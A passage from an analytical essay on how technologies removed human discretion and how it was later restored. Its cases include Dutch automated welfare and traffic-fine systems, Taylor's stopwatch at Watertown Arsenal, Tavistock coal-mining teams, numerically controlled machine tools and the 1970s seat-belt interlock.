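# Historical corrections to technologies that reduced human discretion, and the conditions for them

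## Discretion, how technology removes it, and what counts as a correction

Discretion is the power to choose among permitted courses of action by one's own judgement. A machinist has it when he decides how to cut a part, and a welfare officer has it when she decides whether a claimant had a good excuse for a late form. Employers, governments and manufacturers have often introduced technologies that reduced discretion, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a by-product of making work cheaper or more uniform. Legislatures, courts, engineers and managers later restored some of it. The cases run from the factories of the early twentieth century to recent disputes over automated decision systems, which are software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, using methods that range from fixed rules to machine learning.

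The ICLR, which publishes law reports for England and Wales, describes discretion as freedom to decide within a range of options. The legislation that confers the power usually sets the limits, and the decision maker may still have to give reasons that a court can examine. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, takes a finer distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In the strong sense, an official has discretion when the law leaves the outcome open and either answer would be lawful. Dworkin also recognised two weaker senses. In one, an official has to use judgement because nobody could apply the standard mechanically. In the other, an official has the last word because no superior can reverse the decision. An official may have the last word without using judgement, as when a clerk still has the authority to sign a decision but the judgement behind it is now made elsewhere.

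Four groups can lose discretion. Workers lose it over the method and pace of their own work. Front-line officials, whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, lose it over the cases of citizens they deal with. Professionals such as doctors, judges and teachers lose it over matters they were trusted to decide because of their training. The people a decision is about (the claimant, the driver, the patient) lose choices such as whether to explain themselves and what to put forward. One device can affect these groups differently. A speed camera takes away the police officer's option of letting a driver off with a warning and the driver's chance to ask for one, but it also protects drivers who would have made a bad impression on the officer.

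### Three ways of removing it

Managers can use technology to prescribe a procedure. A call-centre worker reads from a script on a screen, much as factory workers once had to keep to stopwatch times. Designers can also build a device that physically blocks an action. The seat-belt interlock of the 1970s kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, and an alcohol interlock keeps it from starting until the driver passes a breath test. In May 2026, the Dutch Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) was considering bringing back the alcohol interlock but had no funding for it. An organisation can also move the decision into software. For example, a camera photographs a number plate and a computer issues the fine before any official has looked at the case.

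How a technology removes discretion affects what people can do about it. A worker can depart from a script and risk a reprimand, but a driver can get past a lock only by tampering with it. When software decides a case, nobody is there to make an exception, so anyone who wants one has to find a person afterwards.

### From street level to system level

The best-known account of the move into software is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which traced two Dutch public services, student grants and traffic enforcement, over several decades.

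Officials at the State Student Grants Department once used their own judgment to assess each applicant's talent and need. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned them to ask how they were doing. They estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

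In the mid-1960s the department began to mechanise. At first the computers only stored data and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so fixed categories spread back through the whole process. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act laid down the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in forms, the software produced the decision, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, so the typing clerks began to disappear as well. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, an agency in which software settles individual cases, so discretion lies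 with the people who design it.

| Stage | Role of the computer | Human part in a single case | Where discretion lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Stores data | Full | With the official who handles the case |
| Screen-level | Assesses the case | Partial | Little remains with officials; much has moved into the program |
| System-level | Carries out and controls the whole process | None, unless the citizen objects | With system designers, legal staff and IT experts |

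Traffic enforcement in the Netherlands changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a speeding case could pass from a police officer to a public prosecutor and then to a subdistrict judge, each of whom could consider the circumstances. That year, the country moved such offences from criminal to administrative law, and a new collection agency, the CJIB, began to turn camera data into fines automatically. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026) lists 7,570,861 traffic fines for 2025. Only 7.8% followed a stop, which Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag* (2026) describes as the police physically halting a driver on the road.

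On this account, discretion moves to the designers, who decide what a vague statutory term will mean in code. Their choice then applies to every case, so a designer's misreading can make all of them wrong, rather than only those one official handles. The student-grant software, for example, contained a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court did not accept. Bovens and Zouridis add that the Netherlands never explicitly debated whether the change was desirable. Politicians approved amendments and IT budgets as they came up. The shift was easiest where the law already had an if/then form and a centralised agency handled a very large number of similar cases.

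Nearly two decades later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that this pattern had gone further. Software decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens submitted each year. Data analysts had gained discretion of their own, for instance in looking for patterns that mark a return as a fraud risk. In both systems the decision rules had become almost impossible to trace, because programmers had been adding to old software for years and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of it. This makes discretion harder to restore, since someone must first find the rules that replaced it.

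The thesis has limits, some of which Bovens and Zouridis state themselves. It covers large "decision-making factories", not teaching, nursing or most police work. Its examples are also what *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classes as hand-coded systems, in which people write the rules in code instead of the system learning them from data. And officials sometimes keep more discretion than the organisation chart suggests. Zouridis and colleagues describe staff who adjust what they enter to get the result they want, and cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar which concluded that discretion in such agencies was hidden and had not really shifted.

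*Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) distinguishes the discretion that rules grant from the discretion officials use and the discretion they perceive. It measured perceived discretion in an autumn 2018 survey of inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, which received 549 complete responses. Of these 549 inspectors, 82 worked with INSPECT, a system that turned their observations into a verdict on whether a business complied. They could depart from the verdict only with a supervisor's permission.

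INSPECT users perceived slightly less discretion (standardised coefficient −0.086, p = 0.069, significant only at the lenient 10% level). They also reported a more legalistic enforcement style (0.097, p = 0.044) and, against the researchers' expectation, somewhat more attention to the views of colleagues and others, though this too was significant only at the 10% level. De Boer and Raaphorst found no clear difference in how far inspectors explained rules and weighed mitigating circumstances. In their tests, lower perceived discretion did not account for the differences in style.

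This evidence is thin because the survey was conducted only once, INSPECT was not assigned at random, and the only measure of discretion was a question about whether working with the authority's intervention policy "feels like a harness", which is not quite about software. If the result holds, though, a system can steer officials without making them feel much more constrained, and their complaints would be a poor measure of the discretion they have lost.

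### The case for removing discretion

The old grants office, where a student's grant could depend on a glimpse of a car from a window, shows why people wanted to take these choices away. Judges differ on a much larger scale. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), a report by a US data research project, found that in the San Francisco immigration court one judge had granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%, over about six years. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) notes that denial rates also depend on the types of case, whether the applicant is in detention and current policy, so the judges' own views don't explain the whole gap. But a difference of more than 90 percentage points within one court is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike.

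Timing may also affect who gets an exception. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) models front-line staff who can override a recommendation about whom to serve first but must ration their overrides over a period. In the accompanying data, override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Unless applicants' needs follow the same calendar, some people got an exception partly because of when they came.

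Discretion can also hide bias against a whole group. Wenger and Wilkins (2009), in *At the Discretion of Rogue Agents*, used data from US states for 1992 to 2005 to study what happened when people could claim unemployment benefit by telephone instead of in person. The number of women receiving benefit rose, while the number of men did not change. They attribute this to the removal of a bias that women had faced at the office, though they inferred the bias from the pattern and did not observe it. These women seem to have benefited when officials lost discretion.

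Discretion also takes time, and no prosecutor's office could look closely at seven and a half million traffic fines a year. An evaluation summarised in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen found the traffic-fine system robust and effective for its original purpose, and credited standardisation, automation and legal protection that was adequate in principle. The system had relieved the criminal courts and prosecutors of many small cases and kept fine collection high.

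*Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (2024) examined audit data from US unemployment insurance. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, it found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. Schneider, writing about judges, argues for keeping some discretion because rules have gaps, conflict with each other, and sometimes defeat their own purpose. He also argues that abuse of discretion is less common than critics fear, citing a study of Massachusetts after judges there gained the power to decide whether a minor could have an abortion without parental consent. The judges virtually never refused, although many were Catholic men who presumably opposed abortion. Schneider does not prefer either rules or discretion in general, and argues for looking at the mix in each setting. Reversals call for the same caution,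 because returning a choice to an official may bring back good judgement in hard cases, prejudice in ordinary ones, or both.

### Correction and redress

A correction, in the sense that matters here, is a later change in law, technology or organisation that returns some of the discretion a technology removed. The word describes the direction of the change and leaves open whether anyone is better off. Corrections take five forms:

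- A ban, by which a legislature, court or employer forbids the technology or a particular use of it.
- A redesign, which keeps the technology but opens up choices within it. The makers of INSPECT could have let inspectors change a verdict without asking a supervisor.
- A counter-technology, a tool or design that gives back a choice another technology removed. A browser add-on that stops videos from playing automatically is a small example.
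- A right to override or review. Override is the power of the person operating a system to depart from its output. Human review is a fresh look by a person at a decision a system has already made.
- Reorganised work, in which the machine stays and managers change who does what around it, so that workers regain decisions about their tasks.

Dissatisfaction alone may not produce any of these. By the mid-1990s the Dutch student-grant clerks found their work had become like a conveyor-belt job, and large numbers of students were complaining. The agency did reorganise, but it increased automation. Discretion can also return without anyone intending it. In April 2019 the responsible minister announced an end to the development of INSPECT because of its cost and poor project management, without mentioning inspectors' freedom to judge.

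The change at the CJIB, the traffic-fine agency, was a modest correction of the override-or-review kind. A letter to the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026), reports that since 1 June 2025 the agency has been able to waive all or part of the increases it adds to fines if the driver could not help the delay or the effect would be disproportionately harsh. By the end of February 2026 it had received about 760 requests. At the time of the letter it had granted nearly 390 and refused about 160. The correction lag, the time from a technology's first use to the change that restored discretion, was 35 years, counting from 1990. The restored discretion applies only to the increases, not to the original fine.

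Redress, meaning repayment, an apology or a revised decision for those harmed, differs from correction because it may leave discretion as reduced as before. The case of the Dutch student finance agency, now called DUO, shows the difference. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk-based method to select almost 25,000 students for home visits, which checked whether students receiving the higher grant for living away from their parents actually lived elsewhere. In 2023 journalists revealed that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. The education minister halted the algorithm, according to Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024), and the cabinet later decided to reverse the fines and repayment demands.

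Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter from April, sets out additional compensation of €500 for students who had only a home visit and €2,000 plus interest for those who also had to pay. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubted that it would be objective, and expects to finish in 2030. All this is generous redress. Halting the algorithm removed one constraint, but DUO and the ministry were still designing the new checking process in April 2026. That design will determine how much judgement DUO's staff have and how much chance students have to explain their situation.

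### Questions to put to each case

The same questions make it possible to compare a factory dispute with a failed benefits system:

- What choice did the technology remove, and from whom?
- Who was harmed, and could they show it?
- Who had the power to change the technology or the rules around it?
- What workable alternative existed at the time?
- What did the change restore, and for how long?

The last question has to be answered from practice as well as from the law. Dutch social security laws have long allowed agencies not to reclaim money for "urgent reasons", but a member of parliament said in a June 2026 debate, in a transcript published by 1848, that appeals to the clause almost never succeeded. Plans for new discretion can also stall. A bill to amend general administrative law would make more room for the "human measure", according to *Uitvoeringstoets Wetsvoorstel versterking waarborgfunctie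 Awb* (2024), a study by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. Heerma (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, then told parliament that the government would revise important parts of the bill and phase it in so that agencies could carry it out.

No single kind of evidence answers all these questions. Workplace histories and archives show what people wanted and the order in which things happened, but one history cannot establish that a particular condition was necessary. Legislative and court records show who had the power to act and what they changed, but are much less informative about what happened afterwards in offices and on shop floors. A natural experiment, in which a change made for other reasons lets researchers compare similar cases with and without it, can show how more or less discretion affected outcomes in one place and period.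 Controlled trials isolate an effect best, but often over a short time, and they seldom explain why a legislature or an employer would adopt the change. Case reports on withdrawn systems can document harm in detail, but they over-represent failures that somebody managed to expose, and collections of these reports have the same bias even when they are large enough to show patterns.

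## Workplace histories: the stopwatch, mechanised coal mining and programmed machine tools

### The stopwatch at Watertown Arsenal

In a time study, an observer splits a job into small steps, times each with a stopwatch, and uses the results to set a standard time for the whole job. The American engineer Frederick W. Taylor made this the best-known part of scientific management, his system for running factories, in which managers rather than craftsmen decide how to do each job and how long it should take. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, lists reasons machinists deliberately held back their output: they wanted some time to themselves, they feared that high production would lead managers to cut the piece rate, and they stretched out the work when layoffs seemed likely. Taylor called this "systematic soldiering" and designed his system partly to stop it.

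Watertown Arsenal, an army plant near Boston, employed about 400 men, mostly to make gun carriages for coastal defence. Little of the work was repetitive, and the men were paid by the day. *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (Westlander, 2020) relies largely on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor for the course of events. General William Crozier, the army's head of weapons production, admired Taylor and ordered the arsenal to try his methods. Managers spent two years on training, new tools and reorganising the shops before the timing began. Crozier thought the men would not strike and risk jobs that gave them an eight-hour day, paid leave and generous injury compensation. Taylor's time-study specialist, Dwight Merrick, began in the machine shop, where nobody protested.

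The foundry was different. In August 1911 Merrick timed a moulder with twenty years' experience who was making a pommel, and set the job at 24 minutes. A man who kept up that rate would earn a bonus of a third of his day's pay, and one who took 40 minutes would get only the ordinary day wage. The moulder complained that even 40 minutes was too short. A manager agreed to allow 50, the time the moulder had taken before Merrick came. By then a workmate had also timed the moulder in secret, at about 44 minutes.

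These figures can both be right, since 24 minutes was a target and 44 was what the job took. But on the workmate's figure the moulder would have earned no bonus, and the men could not check how Merrick, who wasn't a moulder himself, had arrived at his target. When a congressman later asked Taylor how he calculated the allowance for interruptions and delays, Taylor answered, "Through a very careful study". Somebody still has to decide how much time to add to a stopwatch reading for rest, delay and caution. The man with the watch now made that judgement instead of the moulder.

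Twenty-four moulders wrote to the head of the arsenal that the method was humiliating and "un-American in principle", and asked him to stop it. The next day Merrick quarrelled with another experienced moulder, who had refused to let anyone time him. The arsenal dismissed the moulder, and the others walked out with him without first telling their union in Boston. They were back at work in less than a week. According to Westlander, they disliked having someone watch them and objected to standard times that ignored the need to slow down at dangerous points.

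A short walkout by a few dozen men became a national matter largely because they worked for the federal government. Boston newspapers covered the walkout, the moulders' union reported it to members of Congress and the American Federation of Labor, and the House of Representatives set up a special committee. Its chairman, William B. Wilson, was a former coal miner and union official who later became Secretary of Labor. The committee started at the arsenal in October 1911 and took nearly two thousand pages of testimony.

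Taylor appeared before the committee in January 1912. Nelson (1992) recounts in *A Mental Revolution* that he described scientific management as a "complete mental revolution" by workers and managers, not the stopwatch or any other device. Wilson asked how a worker could protect himself in the meantime. Taylor replied that he could refuse to work at the set pace, and that managers would look carefully into any complaint. Wilson objected that managers held the power, so they also set the terms on which a worker could complain. They disagreed about whether an employer's promise of fairness can substitute for a limit that the employer cannot remove.

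The committee's report in 1912 recommended no legislation, but the unions kept pressing for it. In March 1915 Congress added a clause to the army and navy appropriation acts that barred using their funds to pay the salary of any officer, manager or foreman while he was timing a government employee's job with a stopwatch or other time-measuring device. The clause also barred using the funds for premiums or bonuses on top of regular wages, except as rewards for suggestions that improved a plant or saved money. Congress repeated the clause in later appropriation acts and dropped it only in 1949.

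The correction lag was therefore under four years, counting from the timing in the foundry, and the correction lasted more than thirty years. It was also narrow. The arsenal could keep its new tools and planning methods, and the ban covered only work that these acts funded, so private employers could still time their workers. According to Nelson, many machine-shop owners had introduced time study and incentive pay to raise output and to draw their employees away from the machinists' union. Most adopted only the parts of the system that suited them, and Taylorism remained influential in American industry long after Taylor died in 1915.

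Workers in private firms had to rely on informal methods. Noble cites the sociologist Donald Roy, who took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s and found the men still deciding among themselves how much to produce. When a superintendent demanded 25 or 30 pieces by eleven o'clock, two workmates laughed aloud, and he ended up grinning himself. Methods engineers had failed to make rate-setting a science, so the men had room to bargain. Their discretion had no legal protection and depended on how well they stuck together.

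### From the self-directing team to the longwall shift

Machines reduced a different kind of discretion in the British coal industry. Before mechanisation, a small group of miners commonly did the whole cycle of work on a short stretch of coal and decided among themselves who did what. Mechanical cutters and conveyors allowed miners to work a much longer face. A typical "longwall" unit had two faces of 80 yards each, with a tunnel between them. On one shift, men cut under the coal with electrical machines, drilled it and brought it down with explosives. On the next, fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels.

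Each shift depended on the previous one finishing its work. But under the conventional arrangement, each man had one task, with its own rate of pay, and no responsibility for anything else. Supervisors had to coordinate work that the miners had once coordinated themselves.

In a well-known 1951 paper, the social scientist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth, both of the Tavistock Institute in London, described the effects of mechanisation. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, they found that it had broken up the social structure of the workers it was meant to help. Trist and Bamforth wrote that miners coped by forming small cliques, looking after themselves, blaming other shifts and staying away from work.

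Their paper left out the development that had prompted it. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Bamforth had revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a new way of working in the Haighmoor seam, where better roof control had made short faces practical again. The area manager supplied the technical plan. The men, with their union's support, proposed to staff it with groups that exchanged jobs and shifts and needed very little supervision. They told the researchers that they had based this on mining practice before mechanisation. But the regional board of the National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised industry, was trying to tighten managerial control to mechanise faster. The board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the paper.

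The Tavistock researchers took their measurements later and elsewhere. McLennan writes in *British Coal Industries* that early in 1955 a government-sponsored team became interested in a new form of organisation at a mine in north-west Durham and decided to compare two longwalls. Trist, Higgin and colleagues report the results in *Alternative Work Organizations*. The two faces lay in the same seam at neighbouring pits and used the same cutting technology. On the "composite" face, all the men had several skills, shared one pay note equally and allocated the jobs themselves.

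| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Groups with separate pay | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Face time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
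| Absence caused by accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Tons per man-shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the time lost on the conventional face went on work that one group had made for another. The cuttermen, whose pay depended on the yards they cut, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers set the roof supports without much thought for the pullers who had to move them. Nobody minded much, because the extra work was paid too. On the composite face, a shift that finished early started on the next task.

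The organisation of work can't explain all of the raw difference in output, which was about 50%. The composite face had 26 inches of coal, while the conventional face had 21 inches and a worse haulage system. Trist and colleagues estimated what each face could have produced and made an allowance for the haulage, which reduced the gap to roughly a fifth, close to the 25% that Trist gives in the later account. This is still a big difference, but it depends on the researchers' own estimates and on one pair of faces. They acknowledge that the best conventional faces would have beaten the weaker composite ones.

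Pay also complicates the comparison. The composite team shared a bonus, and 42% of its possible earnings depended on output. The shared bonus might have made the men more careful about the next shift even if managers had still allocated the jobs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pay from the effect of changing who allocated the jobs.

Trist and colleagues also compared two composite teams that worked side by side in the same pit, with the same pay agreement and equipment. One team kept each man in a particular job, while the other rotated its men through the jobs. The rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When conditions in the seam got worse, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs and hardly changed in the other. With pay held constant, rotation seems to have reduced strain on the men more than it raised output. Both teams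 had chosen their own arrangements, so letting teams organise themselves did not ensure that they chose the more effective way.

### Why the mining teams did not spread

Good results did not persuade the industry. The researchers reported to the Coal Board in 1958, and Trist says the board did not dispute their findings. It was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset the union, whose cooperation it needed for a national pay agreement on mechanised faces. The Durham miners' association sent the report to the union's national executive, and the Tavistock Institute heard nothing back.

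An earlier scheme in the East Midlands had gone further before it collapsed. W. V. Sheppard, an area manager, had developed a method of continuous mining in which groups of 20 to 25 men carried out all the operations on one shift for the same daily wage. Productivity was high and the method began to spread to six pits. Then a new divisional chairman took over. He saw the method only as a trial of Sheppard's cutting machine, and a rival machine looked more promising. The regional union negotiated special pay for the operators of new equipment, which divided the groups. The conventional system was back within a year or two. Trist also offers a psychoanalytic explanation, that such innovations attract unconscious envy, but the change of chairman and the new pay scales seem enough to explain the collapse.

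So managers could undo a correction of this kind without deciding against it. Something similar happened at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, where workers drew up their own plan in 1953 for teams to run groups of looms. By the mid-1970s the sheds with automatic looms still used the method, but the others had slipped back because training lapsed and new middle managers knew little about how it had begun. In the United States, a trial at the Rushton coal mine in the 1970s failed to spread to the whole mine.

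Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, find that miners kept their autonomy through changes in pay and several new technologies, and lost it only when full automation brought in surveillance systems that let managers see their work. This seems to conflict with the Tavistock account, in which the longwall had already broken up the groups. Both may be right if miners kept or rebuilt informal cooperation under the official system. In that case, the cutting machine would have done less lasting damage to their discretion than the surveillance systems did.

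### Numerical control and the method that lost

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to the right shape and size. A machinist traditionally read the drawing, chose the order of the cuts and set the speed, feeling and listening for trouble as he worked. After the Second World War, engineers wanted to automate these machines but still use them for many different parts. This required storing instructions on a tape, which they could do in two ways.

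General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements, and with them the machinist's own skill, on magnetic tape. The machine could then repeat the movements.

Numerical control did not require a machinist to demonstrate the work. A programmer turned the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, a Michigan contractor who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated the first such machine in 1952. Planning the cut was now done in an office, and in principle the operator only had to load the metal and press a button.

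By 1979, when Noble, a historian of technology, wrote about these machines, numerical control had won out over record-playback, which few people remembered. Noble argues that this happened because managers wanted control over the shop floor and engineers had come to share their distrust of workers. One person who saw record-playback demonstrated wanted something "that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of feeds, speeds and output with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

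The rival explanation is technical. The Air Force wanted wing sections and engine blades with complicated curves, some of which required a machine to move along four or five axes at once. Noble concedes that record-playback could not make such parts, and that numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fixtures that guided conventional machines. The Air Force paid for the development, so its needs came first.

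That explains the Air Force's choice, but not why nobody seriously marketed record-playback for the simpler parts that most workshops made. Record-playback could machine those parts to a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as numerical control. Gisholt designed its version for machinists on the shop floor, but Giddings and Lewis, a leading maker of numerical controls, bought Gisholt and shelved the system. General Electric's tape control could still record for years after the feature disappeared from the manuals.

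Government money probably did much to establish numerical control. By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953, only one machine-tool builder had thought it worth investing in. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to buy and maintain over 100 of the machines for its contractors, which led other builders to invest. The Air Force also pushed for a single programming language, APT, which could handle five axes but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Firms that wanted military contracts had to use it. This was close to lock-in, where a technology becomes too costly to leave, whatever its merits. For about a decade, according to Noble, the standard held back simpler languages that might have suited small workshops.

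Britain offers a rough comparison. Hamilton (1997) studied four British projects of the mid-1950s to develop automatic controllers for machine tools. The firms abandoned all four when the market they expected did not appear. British managers presumably wanted control as much as American managers did. If so, that desire was not enough to create a market for expensive machines, although it could still have influenced which design managers preferred once somebody else was paying.

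The timing of General Electric's automation project also weakens the control explanation somewhat. The company's engineers began the project soon after the biggest strike in its history and kept it secret. A magazine article about factories without men had inspired the engineer in charge, but he built record-playback, the system that depended on the machinist. Hostility to labour evidently did not lead directly to one design, and Noble's explanation has stronger evidence for why managers rejected record-playback than for why engineers invented its rival.

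Noble's account is stronger on how managers used the machines once they had them. He asked two shop managers in Connecticut why operators could not write their own programs, many of which were fairly simple. The managers said the operators wouldn't know how to set feeds and speeds. Noble pointed out that the same people had probably been setting them on the older machines. The managers then said the operators couldn't understand the programming language, and Noble replied that operators could often be seen reading the tapes to find out what was coming. One of the managers finally admitted that they did not want the operators to write the programs.

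### Back to the machine

Machinists never lost as much control as the plan required. Metal castings vary, tools wear down and programs contain mistakes, so someone had to watch the cut and intervene. Manufacturers who had put unskilled people on the new machines soon had to upgrade the jobs. Operators could also override the programmed speed with a dial, and Noble found shops where every dial was set to 70 or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by writing programs to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, and then had difficulty producing finished parts.

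Managers occasionally gave discretion back. In one American experiment that Noble describes, operators of numerically controlled machines worked without foremen or a punch clock, scheduled their own parts and had some training in programming. Absenteeism, staff turnover and scrap all fell. The company ended the experiment after a few years, saying that it would cost too much to extend the scheme and its bonus as the union wanted. The union's business agent thought the company was worried about losing control of the workforce. Both explanations could be true, since a wider scheme would have cost more and given up more control.

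By the late 1970s a cheaper option was becoming available. Manufacturers could build a small computer into the control of a single machine, which was called computer numerical control, or CNC. An operator could now correct or write a program beside the machine. This made CNC a potential counter-technology, because it could return to machinists the choices that the programming office had taken over. Whether it did depended on who was allowed to program at the machine.

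Noble compares two plants with the same kinds of machine, similar products and roughly the same number of employees. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, and managers often locked the controls. If a faulty program stopped a machine at night, after the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stay idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely changed the order of the cuts or rewrote parts of the program. Once satisfied, they saved a corrected version, which a programmer approved for the library. One programmer there said he did not mind the changes, because the operator knew best.

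Kongsberg had unusual advantages, even for Norway. Its metalworkers' union was powerful, and Norwegian law gave unions a right to information. In 1971 the union hired the Norwegian Computing Center to study the new systems without management taking part. Later agreements let unions join in decisions about technology, and a "data shop steward" examined each proposed system for features that would measure individual workers. The local union assigned another man to make sure the steward did not turn into a technician and lose touch with the shop floor. The operators' freedom to edit was therefore backed by a union that could assess a technical proposal before the equipment arrived.

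Small workshops may have reached a similar result with much less effort. In a letter printed in The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a computer company serving toolmakers, argued that Noble had generalised from the aerospace industry. In the small shops Kuttner knew, owners bought numerical control because it suited medium-sized batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 parts. An experienced machinist ran the machine and planned the work. Kuttner estimated that such shops had about 90% of the machines.

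The journalist James Fallows, whose review of Noble's book had prompted the letter, replied by citing a 1983 inventory in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of numerically controlled equipment. Kuttner's figure therefore looks far too high. Those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so by 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in larger plants than machine tools in general. Fallows added that prices were falling and the smallest shops were increasing their share.

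Maryellen Kelley provided more systematic evidence from American plants that used programmable machines. Her *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* (1989) found that office staff and shop-floor workers often shared control, and that neither strict separation of planning from machining nor full control by machinists was the general trend. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) examined what distinguished the plants that gave programming work to blue-collar machinists. It used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers in 21 manufacturing industries, with a random sample drawn to cover plants of different sizes.

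The technology and the product market did not by themselves determine who programmed the machines. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to offer machinists the most opportunities to program, even after allowing for technical and economic conditions. Kuttner was apparently right about how small shops worked, even if he overestimated how many of the machines they had. The survey is limited because managers were describing what they permitted, and the dials set at 70% suggest that practice on the shop floor could be rather different. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that programmable machines leave a manager only one sensible way to divide the work. The US Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar view in *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, a 1984 chapter that traced the effects of these machines to their design, how employers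 introduced them and what managers hoped to achieve.

Workers who lost their jobs to automated machine tools did not share in the discretion that came back. NBER's *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation* summarises research by Leah Platt Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith on the years from 1970 to 2010. Investment grew faster and labour productivity was higher in industries more exposed to CNC. The machines needed highly skilled people to program and repair them, but displaced semi-skilled workers who had operated tools by hand. A machinist who learned to program might end up with more say over the work than before.

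### How far the records can settle causes

Workplace histories are good at recovering alternatives that later users of a technology would not know had existed, but less good at showing which of several motives decided a choice. Some of the most quotable evidence on record-playback comes from interviews conducted roughly thirty years after the event, when the engineers knew which system had won and may have made their reasons sound neater than they were. The files needed to check their memories are incomplete. Noble (2011) notes in the acknowledgements of *Forces of Production* that someone had destroyed vital Air Force records before the research began.

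Noble also says he meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement, and the Tavistock researchers wanted to spread the group working they were measuring. These commitments affected which cases they looked for. The Haighmoor seam entered the literature because one of the institute's fellows happened to have worked at that colliery. The commitments don't make the findings false, and both sets of work include evidence that is inconvenient for those aims.

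Disputes also leave more records than quiet acceptance does. The conflict at the Watertown foundry produced a petition, newspaper reports and congressional testimony, whereas the machinists who let Merrick time them without protest left much less evidence. A history based only on the foundry would make resistance to the stopwatch look more automatic than it was. Quiet corrections are easy to miss for the same reason. When Hugh Murray of the Tavistock Institute later searched the archives of the British coalfields, he found quite a few composite agreements from the mid-1950s, which Trist reports were regarded at the time simply as wage settlements. Kelley's survey could detect similar arrangements in American machine shops because it sampled plants at random instead of relying on disputes to identify them.

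## Legislative and court records: seat-belt interlocks, benefit data matching and truck logging devices

Congress took more than three years to act on the Watertown moulders' complaint about the stopwatch. Some sixty years later, it took fourteen months to get rid of another unpopular device, the seat-belt interlock. The matching of government files to catch benefit fraud and the electronic logbook in trucks both stayed, with new limits on their use.

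### A car that would not start

In the early 1970s new American cars had seat belts, but only 12 to 15% of people wore them. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, wanted "passive restraints", meaning air bags or belts that fasten themselves. When these were delayed, it let manufacturers fit a warning light and a buzzer that sounded for at least a minute. Drivers soon found they could silence the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or leaving it buckled behind them.

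NHTSA intended the interlock to defeat these tricks until air bags were ready. From 15 August 1973, every new car without passive restraints had to have one. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the engine would start only if the driver was in the seat and the belts were latched or pulled out by more than four inches. The driver also had to sit down before fastening the belt, so a permanently buckled belt no longer worked.

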